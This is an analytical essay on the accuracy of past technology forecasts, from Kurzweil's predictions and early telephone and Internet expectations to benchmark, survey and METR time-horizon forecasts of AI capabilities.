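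Graders also differ in how they divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. This is wrong if graded as one prediction and half right if graded as two, although the correct half was obvious in 1999. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* raised a related problem. When three predictions depend on a fourth, a forecaster may count four successes if the fourth comes true, but only one mistake if it fails.

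The way grades are combined can greatly affect a set of forecasts' score. For the 2019 predictions, about 12% of all individual grades were "true" and about half were "false". Luu called the 12% nonsensical because volunteers could skip statements, and instead averaged the grades for each statement. By that method, three of the 105 statements (3%) round to "true" and 32 round to "false".

Luu's objection seems too strong here. The volunteers made 3,078 of the 3,570 possible assessments, or 86%, so skipped statements can't have distorted the total very much. The 12% figure is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen volunteer would call a randomly chosen statement true, while the 3% figure is the share of statements that the volunteers came close to agreeing were true. Luu's objection is stronger for the 2009 predictions, which had far fewer grades per statement.

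Similar disputes arose over three science fiction writers. Arb Research, a small consultancy, looked for predictions in the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had suggested these three because they were famous for entertaining people rather than for being right. Asimov and Clarke got roughly half of their long-range predictions right, and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky thought this record was fine, although he was not impressed by Heinlein, who made outlandish predictions about space travel and was right mainly when he ruled out things that were probably impossible anyway, such as time travel.

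Luu thinks Karnofsky rounded up. Karnofsky left near misses out of the calculation, whereas Luu counts them as misses. If a writer has 40 hits, 40 misses and 20 near misses, the hit rate is 50% by Karnofsky's method and 40% by Luu's. Luu also found statements among Arb's successes that hardly count as predictions. They included a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, a statement that society "may well" make full use of computers to encourage creativity, and a statement that the effects of pollution would become more apparent. All three are about use or its consequences. Luu picked them as bad examples, so they may not be typical, but they show how a generous grader can raise the hit rate for forecasts of use by accepting statements that could hardly turn out false.

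### Capability and use in Kurzweil's predictions

Luu's list makes it possible to compare Kurzweil's capability forecasts with his use forecasts. Luu gives a reason for a yes-or-no grade in 29 cases. We can count a prediction as capability if working machines alone would make it true, and as use if people would also have to adopt them or live differently. That machines would let paraplegics walk is a capability forecast by this rule. That people would talk and gesture to their computers instead of typing is a use forecast. The results are:

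| Type | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Use | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Both in one prediction | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correct capability forecast was that people would be able to give their computers spoken commands. The correct use forecast, which Luu marked "Yes?", was about technology for deaf people, including the wide use of cochlear implants. The correct forecast about both capability and use was that machine translation would be much better and routinely used.

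The difference between one out of eight and one out of twenty means very little here. If the two successes had fallen at random among the 28 predictions that belong to a single type, at least one would have been a capability forecast about half the time. Some of the sorting is also debatable. A prediction that blind people would find their way and read with the help of machines counts here as use, but someone else might call it capability. The 29 are also not a random sample, because Luu had more to explain in some cases than in others.

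The reasons behind the grades are perhaps more informative than the counts. Kurzweil predicted only that robotic legs would allow paraplegics to walk, which a good prototype might do. Luu writes that a prototype may have existed but that the legs were still not "meaningfully deployed" in 2022, which is a reason to reject an adoption forecast. If graders require wide use before they accept that a capability exists, some of the difference between capability and adoption forecasts will disappear from the scores.

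Dates matter even more. Kurzweil expected a voice-activated typewriter by 1985, translating telephones and live transcription for deaf people by the early 2000s, and computers that made their own art and music by 2019. Luu marked all four wrong, which was reasonable given the deadlines, but all of them work today. If we ignored the dates, at least five of the eight capability forecasts would be right. Some use forecasts would improve too. For example, Luu thought automatic screening of phone calls arguably existed by 2022. Others would still be wrong, because many people still type and many students still have no computer. This fits Muehlhauser's 2014 impression that futurists are often right about what is feasible and too optimistic about when it will happen. Forecasts that are right except for their dates are less helpful to someone deciding what to prepare for in the next five years.

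Some of the 2019 grades don't fit the common claim. Armstrong's volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. The next highest went to the prediction that people would try to protect their privacy with strong encryption, but that databases would record nearly everything they did. Both are about society, and both are predictions that a problem would continue. Such predictions may seem too easy, but Armstrong pointed out that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes.

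The volunteers unanimously judged five statements false, all of them about virtual presence. One was about capability, and said that a person could be fooled about whether someone else was physically in the room. Others were about use, including that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that people would often prefer virtual contact even with a partner who was nearby. Nobody had built the fully convincing equipment Kurzweil had in mind, so the predictions about its popularity were never properly tested and don't show that he misjudged what people want. Some of the effects in Wise's collection also failed because the invention did not arrive.

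### Correcting for the supposed bias

Gerard O'Neill, a futurist on Luu's list who wrote about space colonies, made his own version of the common claim around 1980. He argued that most futurists had overestimated social and political change and underestimated technological change. He thought they had been especially slow to foresee spaceflight, so he predicted that reusable spacecraft of the 1990s would be able to carry several hundred million people a year and that there would be many space colonies by about 2010. Luu found no correct predictions among those whose dates had passed.

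O'Neill may have been right that earlier futurists generally underestimated technology, but that tendency does not show which technologies will advance or how quickly. For example, anyone who extended the very rapid progress in spaceflight up to the Moon landings forward from 1970 would have been badly wrong.

Others on the list foresaw a technical trend but misjudged its use. The business writer Patrick Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become much cheaper, but thought people would therefore have many of them at home. The physicist Michio Kaku misjudged the technology itself. He thought microprocessors would be obsolete by 2020 because a different kind of computer would have to replace them. Luu gives Dixon a hit rate of 10% and Kaku 3%.

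Luu found much better forecasts of use in internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s. Executives there saw, for example, that the web browser could become a more important platform than any operating system. Luu thinks they did well because they understood the technology in depth, while most of the futurists had only a "cocktail party" understanding of their subjects. This seems to contradict Wise, who found that specific expertise made no difference. Wise's finding probably deserves more weight, because Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory and acknowledges that this may have biased the comparison. But the two studies may also measure different kinds of expertise. An engine specialist in 1910 did not necessarily know what customers wanted, whereas Microsoft's executives closely followed both the technology and their competitors' products.

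### Type of forecast or field of technology?

The field of technology can make one type of forecast look better than the other when the type makes no difference at all. Suppose that 80% of forecasts about computers come true and 40% of all others, whether they concern capability or use. If 60% of the use forecasts in a collection are about computers, but only 20% of the capability forecasts are, the hit rates will be

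Use: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%

Capability: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

Use will look 16 points easier to predict than capability, and if the proportions were reversed, capability would look easier. A proper test would compare capability and use forecasts within the same field, with similar lead times and equally precise wording. Kurzweil's predictions come closest because most are about computers, but Luu's explained grades include far too few successes to tell whether his capability or use forecasts were more reliable.

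The evidence that the field matters is stronger than the evidence that the type of forecast does. Kott and Perconti found a 22-point gap between informational and physical technologies. All of their forecasts were about capability, so the type of forecast can't explain the gap. Albright's gap is at least 30 points, but the wording of the forecasts may have contributed to it. "Pervasive business use of computers" is less exact than months of human hibernation, and some of the forecasts about computers may have been easier. Wise's study is still the best evidence among these for a difference between types, but the size of that difference is unknown.

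Forecasts about computers were not always reliable, as Kurzweil's poor record shows. He relied on the same kind of trend that Albright recommends, but he extended it to areas where it did not hold. In 2001, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would rise by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual rate at the time at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Even within computing, a trend in the price and speed of chips is little help in predicting whether people would rather talk to a computer than type.

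## Predictions of how the telephone and the Internet would be used

Differences between fields matter less when all the predictions are about one technology. Researchers have collected predictions about the telephone and, separately, about the Internet. Almost all of these predictions are about use, so the two collections can't show whether capability is easier to predict, but they do show how predictions of use go wrong and how much a hit rate can leave out.

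### What people expected of the telephone

In a 1977 book chapter and a 1983 book, *Forecasting the Telephone*, the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied old predictions about the telephone. *Forecasting the Internet*, a 2002 study by Book and Frontani that borrowed his method, reports that Pool collected 186 predictions spanning 65 years. Most were about whether telephones would be available, what people would use them for, what side effects that use would have, how telephones would interact with other technologies, or whether they would help society reach its goals.

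Pool thought some of these forecasts were good and others bad, and found it hard to say what set the good forecasters apart. The best ones considered the market and the technology together. Alexander Graham Bell, who needed investors as well as a working telephone, did this in an 1878 letter to the organisers of a new telephone company. At the time, people mostly rented telephones in pairs to connect two places. Bell correctly forecast that people would use telephones to talk to any other subscriber, through wires running from a central office to homes, shops and factories, and that wires between cities would follow.

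By contrast, the people who expected the telephone to defeat crime were journalists and reformers, not telephone developers or experts in law enforcement. Perhaps they considered how the telephone would help the police but not how it would help criminals.

People who knew the technology well could also misjudge how it would be used. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* quotes Elisha Gray, who came within hours of beating Bell to the patent office. Gray wrote in 1875 that the "talking telegraph" was very interesting scientifically but had no commercial value at present. In 1926 the radio pioneer Lee De Forest accepted that television might be technically feasible, but considered it a commercial impossibility. Both men were right about the capability and wrong about its use, which is consistent with the common claim. But De Forest's remark comes from a book of experts' mistakes,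 which leaves out the engineers who correctly predicted that a device wouldn't sell.

Predictions about the telephone's effects on society were more ambitious. Rayman's survey of the debate lists claims that it would end letter-writing, smooth out regional dialects and, according to H. G. Wells, reduce traffic jams. Prusak (2013), in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, reports a widespread belief that rulers who could talk to each other directly would never go to war, but gives no source. The German and Russian emperors exchanged telegrams directly in the last days of July 1914, and their countries were at war by 1 August.

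Less dramatic predictions can be hard to score. Pool remarked that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". Rayman reports that Claude Fischer of the University of California studied how Americans used the telephone and concluded that it was impossible to prove that any of the predicted changes had occurred. Fischer thought people had mostly used it to pursue their existing ways of life. The telephone's effect on cities shows the difficulty. Observers said as early as 1902 that it made skyscrapers possible, because people no longer had to be on the ground to do business. *The Communications/Transportation Tradeoff* also links the telephone to scattered business districts and the spread of homes into the suburbs. If both are true, a prediction that the telephone would concentrate cities is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

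### Concerts by telephone

Many people expected the telephone to do what radio later did. In June 1876, Bell impressed the judges at an exhibition in Philadelphia by sending them Hamlet's soliloquy rather than holding a conversation. Visitors to an 1881 exhibition in Paris could listen to the opera by telephone, according to TheArticle's *How the world's only "telephone newspaper" took off*. As late as 1912, the American writer S. C. Gilfillan predicted that people would listen to the Metropolitan Opera in New York by telephone when it was sold out.

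Tivadar Puskás, an engineer who had worked with Thomas Edison, founded a telephone newspaper called Telefon Hírmondó in Budapest in February 1893. Two years later, a visiting correspondent for The World's Paper Trade Review thought it had a great future and would probably compete with printed papers to some extent. In *The Telephone Newspaper*, Denison (1901) describes his visit from America. He had expected a fad with a few score users, but found 6,200 subscribers, including the prime minister. Each had a receiver at home with two ear-pieces and a programme on the wall. For twelve hours a day, readers with strong voices took turns reading out share prices, parliamentary reports and other news, and the company also relayed concerts. Denison thought the news came through very well but the music still needed improvement.

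His figures suggest that subscriptions roughly covered the business's expenses. Its 6,200 subscribers each paid 18 florins a year, compared with 150 for an ordinary telephone. This brought in about 9,300 florins a month, while expenses were between 9,000 and 10,000. Any profit would have had to come mainly from advertisements, which cost one florin for twelve seconds.

Denison expected the idea to reach America soon. In 1910 a promoter told the New York Times that Budapest had 80,000 subscribers, almost thirteen times Denison's count, and that his company would set up similar services in New York and other cities. Services opened in Newark in 1911 and in Portland, Oregon, in 1912, but neither lasted long. The Budapest service did much better and still had some 6,000 subscribers, according to Howell's *Why I Believe in Government Radio* (1922). In December 1925 the Budapest company began to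 broadcast by radio, which gradually replaced the wires. The last subscribers were hospitals, according to Tőzsdemúzeum's *100 years of Hungarian Radio* (2025).

Whether a prediction about use counts as correct can depend on when it is checked. A prediction made in 1890 that people would listen to news and concerts by telephone was true in 1901, at least in Budapest, where about one in every hundred inhabitants subscribed to such a service. It was false by 1950, and it is arguably true again now that people stream music to their phones. The forecasters were right that people wanted news and music at home, but radio could supply both more cheaply and to far more people. To predict that people will use a technology for some purpose, forecasters must also predict that no better alternative will appear.

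Radio surprised people in the opposite way. The History of the Twentieth Century's *The Phone Booth of the Air* (2021) recounts that most people in early 1920 still thought of radio as a wireless telegraph or telephone for two-way communication. That year David Sarnoff, whose employer was about to become part of the new Radio Corporation of America, proposed a receiver that would bring music and news into every home.

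### How the Elon study worked

By the 1960s, some forecasters expected something like the Internet. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs wrote in 1968 that sending pictures and text and operating distant computers would become nearly as universal as the telephone, but that he could not guess how this would change the world. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) discusses the historian Jill Lepore's review of his essay and others from 1968. Lepore concluded that most of the machines people expected had been invented, but that the consequences of most were "wildly different" from those anticipated. Her conclusion is a strong form of the common claim, but it is based on her judgement as a reader rather than a count.

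Book and Frontani, of Elon University, tried to collect predictions about the Internet more systematically. With twelve students, they searched the press for predictions made between 1993, when the first user-friendly web browser appeared, and 1995. They relied mainly on the *New York Times* and the technology magazine *Wired*, but also used other newspapers and magazines, and *Being Digital*, a book by Nicholas Negroponte, who directed the MIT Media Lab. A few of the predictions predate 1993, including one from 1990 about home banking.

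They found 244 predictions and recorded who made each one, its topic and which of four types it was. The first type is a prediction that people will use the Internet in a certain way. The second is a prediction of both a particular use and how that use will change society. The third is a prediction of how widespread use will change society, without naming a particular use. The fourth is any other prediction.

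Book and Frontani drew nine themes from these predictions. People expected the Internet to transform society, the economy, schools and the professions, to make the world smaller, and to produce new hardware and software. They thought its success would depend on content and its growth on reliable infrastructure, and they worried about privacy and security. They predicted shopping more often than any other activity.

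Book and Frontani catalogued the predictions but write that they did not try to grade them, and that most were too vague to measure. Yet they conclude that the successful predictions "far outweigh what is absent", though they counted neither. They also call some sceptics wrong, including a *Newsweek* writer who said that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and that no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher. Most daily newspapers were still in business in 2002, so it was too early to call the first statement wrong, and the second still looks right.

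Most of the people quoted had a stake in the Internet. Anderson notes in *Why Predictions Matter* that people who predict the effects of a new technology often hope to profit from it. They are likely to be enthusiasts, and enthusiasts look good when a technology succeeds as widely as the telephone and the Internet did. A similar collection of predictions about airships would probably make their promoters look foolish.

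### Some of the predictions, checked

The easiest predictions to check are those with a number and a date. The outcomes here are rounded and come from commonly used estimates.

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Negroponte: people online worldwide by 2000 | 1 billion | About 400 million |
| Vinton Cerf, 1994: people online worldwide by the end of the decade | 300 million | About 280 million at the end of 1999 |
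| Cerf, 1992: Americans online by the end of the decade | 100 million | About 100 million at the end of 1999 |
| Dave Chalk: online share of retail purchases by the end of the decade | 5% | Under 1% in the United States |

In 1992, when the world had perhaps ten million Internet users, Cerf, who helped to design the Internet, correctly predicted very fast growth over the next seven years. This counts against the idea that adoption is always hard to forecast. He was less accurate about other countries, where he expected only tens of millions of users and there were about 180 million. Negroponte's prediction of a billion users came true about five years late.

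Book and Frontani say that Chalk, a technology commentator, deliberately kept his 5% forecast for 1999 low. It was still far too high, and Americans did not reach 5% until the early 2010s. Chalk was better at predicting how people would use the Internet than how quickly those uses would spread. He predicted that people would read product reviews online before going to a shop, which many now do.

Other predictions about commerce were wrong about who would benefit. Many people expected producers to sell directly to consumers, without middlemen. Adam Curry of MTV, for example, thought that record companies would send music straight to listeners. Only the technology analyst Esther Dyson, among everyone in the collection, predicted that customers would want middlemen to select products and guarantee that they were authentic. Amazon, Spotify and the app stores have proved her right.

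On democracy, the forecasters disagreed about whether governments could control the Internet. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, thought international boundaries might lose their meaning because people in China and Iraq were already talking to Americans without their governments' knowledge. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for freedom online, thought censoring the Internet was technically impossible. The lawyer Stewart Baker predicted that foreign governments would try to control it once they understood its power. China's extensive censorship shows Baker was right. Like Pool's best forecasters, he considered more than the technology, in his case what governments would want. A Missouri newspaper predicted that democracy would become much more participatory. That prediction is harder to judge because people still disagree about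 whether the Internet has helped or harmed democracy.

Baker also predicted that the biggest threats to privacy would come from what people reveal willingly. This describes social media well, but not the tracking of people who never chose to reveal anything. Philip Agre, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, came closer to predicting such tracking in 1994. According to (Roughly) Daily's *Foresight begins when we accept that we are now creating a civilization*, he foresaw that many organisations, rather than one all-powerful government, would collect data on everything in society.

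### Missing uses and misjudged importance

Book and Frontani also looked for developments that nobody in their collection had predicted. People foresaw that families and friends would email each other, but not the financial crisis of the US Postal Service. They foresaw online shopping, but not the huge growth in parcel delivery that seems an obvious result. Nobody predicted that companies' long-distance phone bills would fall sharply. A hit rate would count the email and shopping predictions as correct and leave out all of these missed developments.

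Lists of what forecasters missed can also be unreliable. Book and Frontani write that the collection contains only one reference to spam, but they quote at least three predictions about it. They were also struck that almost nobody had foreseen the power of Internet service providers such as AOL, through which a large majority of Americans then went online. This looked like a serious omission in 2002, but AOL has since become unimportant and closed its dial-up service in 2025, so someone making the list today would probably not include it.

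Forecasters can also mention a use but misjudge its importance. Billions of people now send each other messages every day, but only one of the collection's 244 predictions (0.4%) was about online chat. It said that chat could never replace meeting in person, which holds up fairly well and might count as a hit. Mobile phones are a similar case. Their success surprised even some of their inventors and promoters, according to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*.

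One could measure this by how much of the later use the forecasts covered. Suppose a forecaster names ten uses of the Internet and people adopt all ten, but these make up only 30% of the time people later spend online. The hit rate is 100%, but the coverage is 30%. A scorer could also compare the share of predictions about each use with that use's share of people's time or spending. This comparison would be rough for press predictions, because magazines print what is interesting, and a writer who mentions virtual reality ten times and chat once doesn't necessarily think virtual reality is ten times as important.

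A hit rate can also understate a forecaster's skill. In *What Next?*, Etheredge (1997) recalls Pool's example of an analyst who gives three possible outcomes probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. Pool said he would predict the third, and also predict that he was wrong. When a technology has many possible uses, even a forecaster who always picks the most likely one may be wrong most of the time.

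## How forecasts of AI capabilities have fared

The evidence about capability forecasts is better for AI than for the telephone or the Internet, because benchmarks measure AI capabilities as numbers that people can check on a set date. Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts of these numbers, often with probabilities, so scorers no longer have to interpret vague terms such as "ubiquitous".

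### Benchmark forecasts from 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two test whether a model can recognise actions in videos and classify images that someone has altered to fool it. The first results came after less than a year:

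| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The results on MATH and MMLU also fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had thought 90% likely. If four such ranges are well calibrated and independent, two or more will miss only about 5% of the time. These weren't independent, since progress in language models raised both scores, so the two misses are somewhat weaker evidence of overconfidence than the 5% figure implies.

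The error on MATH looks even larger when measured in time. The forecasters expected a score of 52% in June 2025, but AI came within two points of that score in June 2022, three years early. Mullins's rule would have allowed an error of about 14 months either way.

This miss was partly bad luck, because Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. The best score until then was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high instead of 38 points too low. Benchmark scores can jump like this, which makes any forecast for a single date risky.

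Hypermind's forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was only about $80 per benchmark. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range they could give. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a forecast of MATH in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that AI would score higher in 2026 than Minerva did in 2022. Steinhardt had found even Hypermind's forecast of 52% for 2025 surprisingly high. A jump did have a precedent, though, since scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction.

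The next year's forecasts were better. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored his own predictions from July 2022 alongside other people's. By 30 June 2023, the best score on MATH was 69.6%, compared with the 21% that Hypermind's forecasters had predicted in 2021. That score fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle of what he expected. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU, where their July 2022 median was 72.5% and GPT-4 later scored about 86%.

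This suggests that people who follow the field closely can predict benchmark scores a year ahead, although the evidence comes from only two questions. Steinhardt also checked his reasoning and found that he had listed most sources of improvement but forgotten that larger models would train on more data.

Two comments on his post show that even these questions were harder to interpret than they look. One participant in the Hypermind contest had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. A forecast of public benchmark scores is therefore partly a guess about what companies have already built. Another reader pointed out that GPT-4 had since reached 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code, which the rules excluded because they did not allow calculators.

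### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in the summer of 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons and others *superforecasters*, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what AI in fact achieved:

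| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, is the easiest of the four questions to score, because AI either reaches the gold standard or doesn't. The superforecasters' Brier score on it was 0.95 (0.977²) and the experts' was 0.84 (0.914²), while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Low probabilities on all four questions are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one bad score, since unlikely events sometimes happen, although the same general progress in language models probably contributed to all four outcomes.

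Some of the error may again be luck. The systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that only one problem that year was hard, instead of the usual two. Epoch AI rated the five solved problems as no harder than ones AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder, and no system found the right answer. With a more typical set, the same systems might have missed gold. But if earlier systems were already close to this level, the forecasters had underestimated them too.

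On average, the experts gave the AI outcomes more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did. This may be partly because the experts had heard news that the superforecasters had not. Steinhardt notes that the superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, because they had not foreseen Minerva. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. Across all their questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

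Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

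Cost is closer to capability, while the amount of carbon removed is closer to adoption because it depends on how many plants companies build and who pays to run them. The larger errors about carbon fit the common claim that forecasts of capability are more reliable than forecasts of adoption, but this is a single pair of questions. Both errors count against O'Neill's idea that forecasters generally underestimate technology.

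Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend. This fits Mullins's finding that forecasts based on measured trends did best.

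### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers about when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. The dates below are those by which the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of reaching each milestone, and the outcomes are approximate.

| Milestone | Even chance by | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2022 |
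| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | 2025, on some Texas highways |
| Prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals | About 2060 | 2026 |

The forecasts for translation and trucks were good, and the one for essays was about three years too late. The forecast for theorems was more than thirty years too late. The researchers were asked about AI that also chose the theorems itself, so it may be a little early to judge that forecast strictly, but 2060 now looks far too late.

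Even someone working full time on the question was too cautious when forecasting over a much shorter period. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Months later, after AI had proved dozens of theorems, Cotra thought the prediction had clearly failed, although *Hurtling through 2026* calls the case more ambiguous on a closer look.

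A table like this exaggerates how often researchers were too cautious, because forecasts for dates after 2026 can already have proved too cautious but can't yet have proved too optimistic. The laundry forecast shows that researchers could also be too optimistic, at least about robots.

Researchers revised their forecasts as AI improved. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, who expected many milestones sooner than researchers surveyed in 2016 had, though forecasts of human-level AI had not changed significantly. Grace's team ran the largest survey, of 2,778 researchers, in the autumn of 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060.

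The same survey gave a date of 2116 for when machines could do every occupation. This is hard to reconcile with its 2047 date for every task, because an occupation consists of tasks. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption by employers, yet asking about occupations instead of tasks made the forecast 69 years later. The survey team cautions that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

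### Extending a trend

METR's method does without expert opinion. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest took a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a program, and the longest took many hours. AI models then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a human a time *t*:

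P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is roughly a fifth of *h*, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a two-hour horizon would therefore succeed at 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works on a task.

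The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending the line gives a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

We can compare the trend with later models by starting from OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. After *d* days, the trend gives

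*h* = 110 minutes × 2^(*d*/207)

| Model | Released | Horizon from trend | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.7 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.9 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.9 hours | About 12 hours |

The GPT-5 figure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The trend was close for the first two models but too low by a factor of about 2.4 for the third. It would not have reached 12 hours until late October 2026, almost nine months after Opus 4.6 came out. The comparison is rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks in between and the measurements are uncertain. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

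One reason for the error is that progress sped up, which Kwa and colleagues had warned might already be happening. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days. Starting from o3, that rate gives a one-month horizon in August 2027, while a doubling time of 207 days gives December 2028. The choice of how much of the past to include in the trend therefore moves the forecast by 16 months.

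In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set a higher median forecast of 24 hours in case the recent, faster pace continued, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Opus 4.6 reached half of that median within weeks (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours.

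METR's tasks were by then becoming too easy to test such a forecast. Only 19 of them took humans longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The full title of its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If forecasters underestimate AI for long enough, it can become too capable for the test to measure before anyone has scored their forecasts.

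### How much a time horizon means

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the estimates of how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

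Equal jumps in the time horizon may not be equal jumps in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who expected the second jump to be as easy as the first would have predicted the trend correctly from a false assumption.

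The more serious problem is that the tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some harder tests in the November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

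Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's trend with the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Someone who read a forecast about benchmark tasks as a forecast about ordinary work could therefore be very wrong. The gap isn't evidence that METR measured its own tasks badly, because the figures come from different kinds of task. It concerns what AI can do, which is a separate question from whether people adopt it.

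### A bias that is hard to correct

Most of these forecasts were too low, but the bias has not been easy to correct, because some people who expected faster progress overshot. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, it reached only 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13. Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey also expected higher scores on this benchmark than AI systems achieved.

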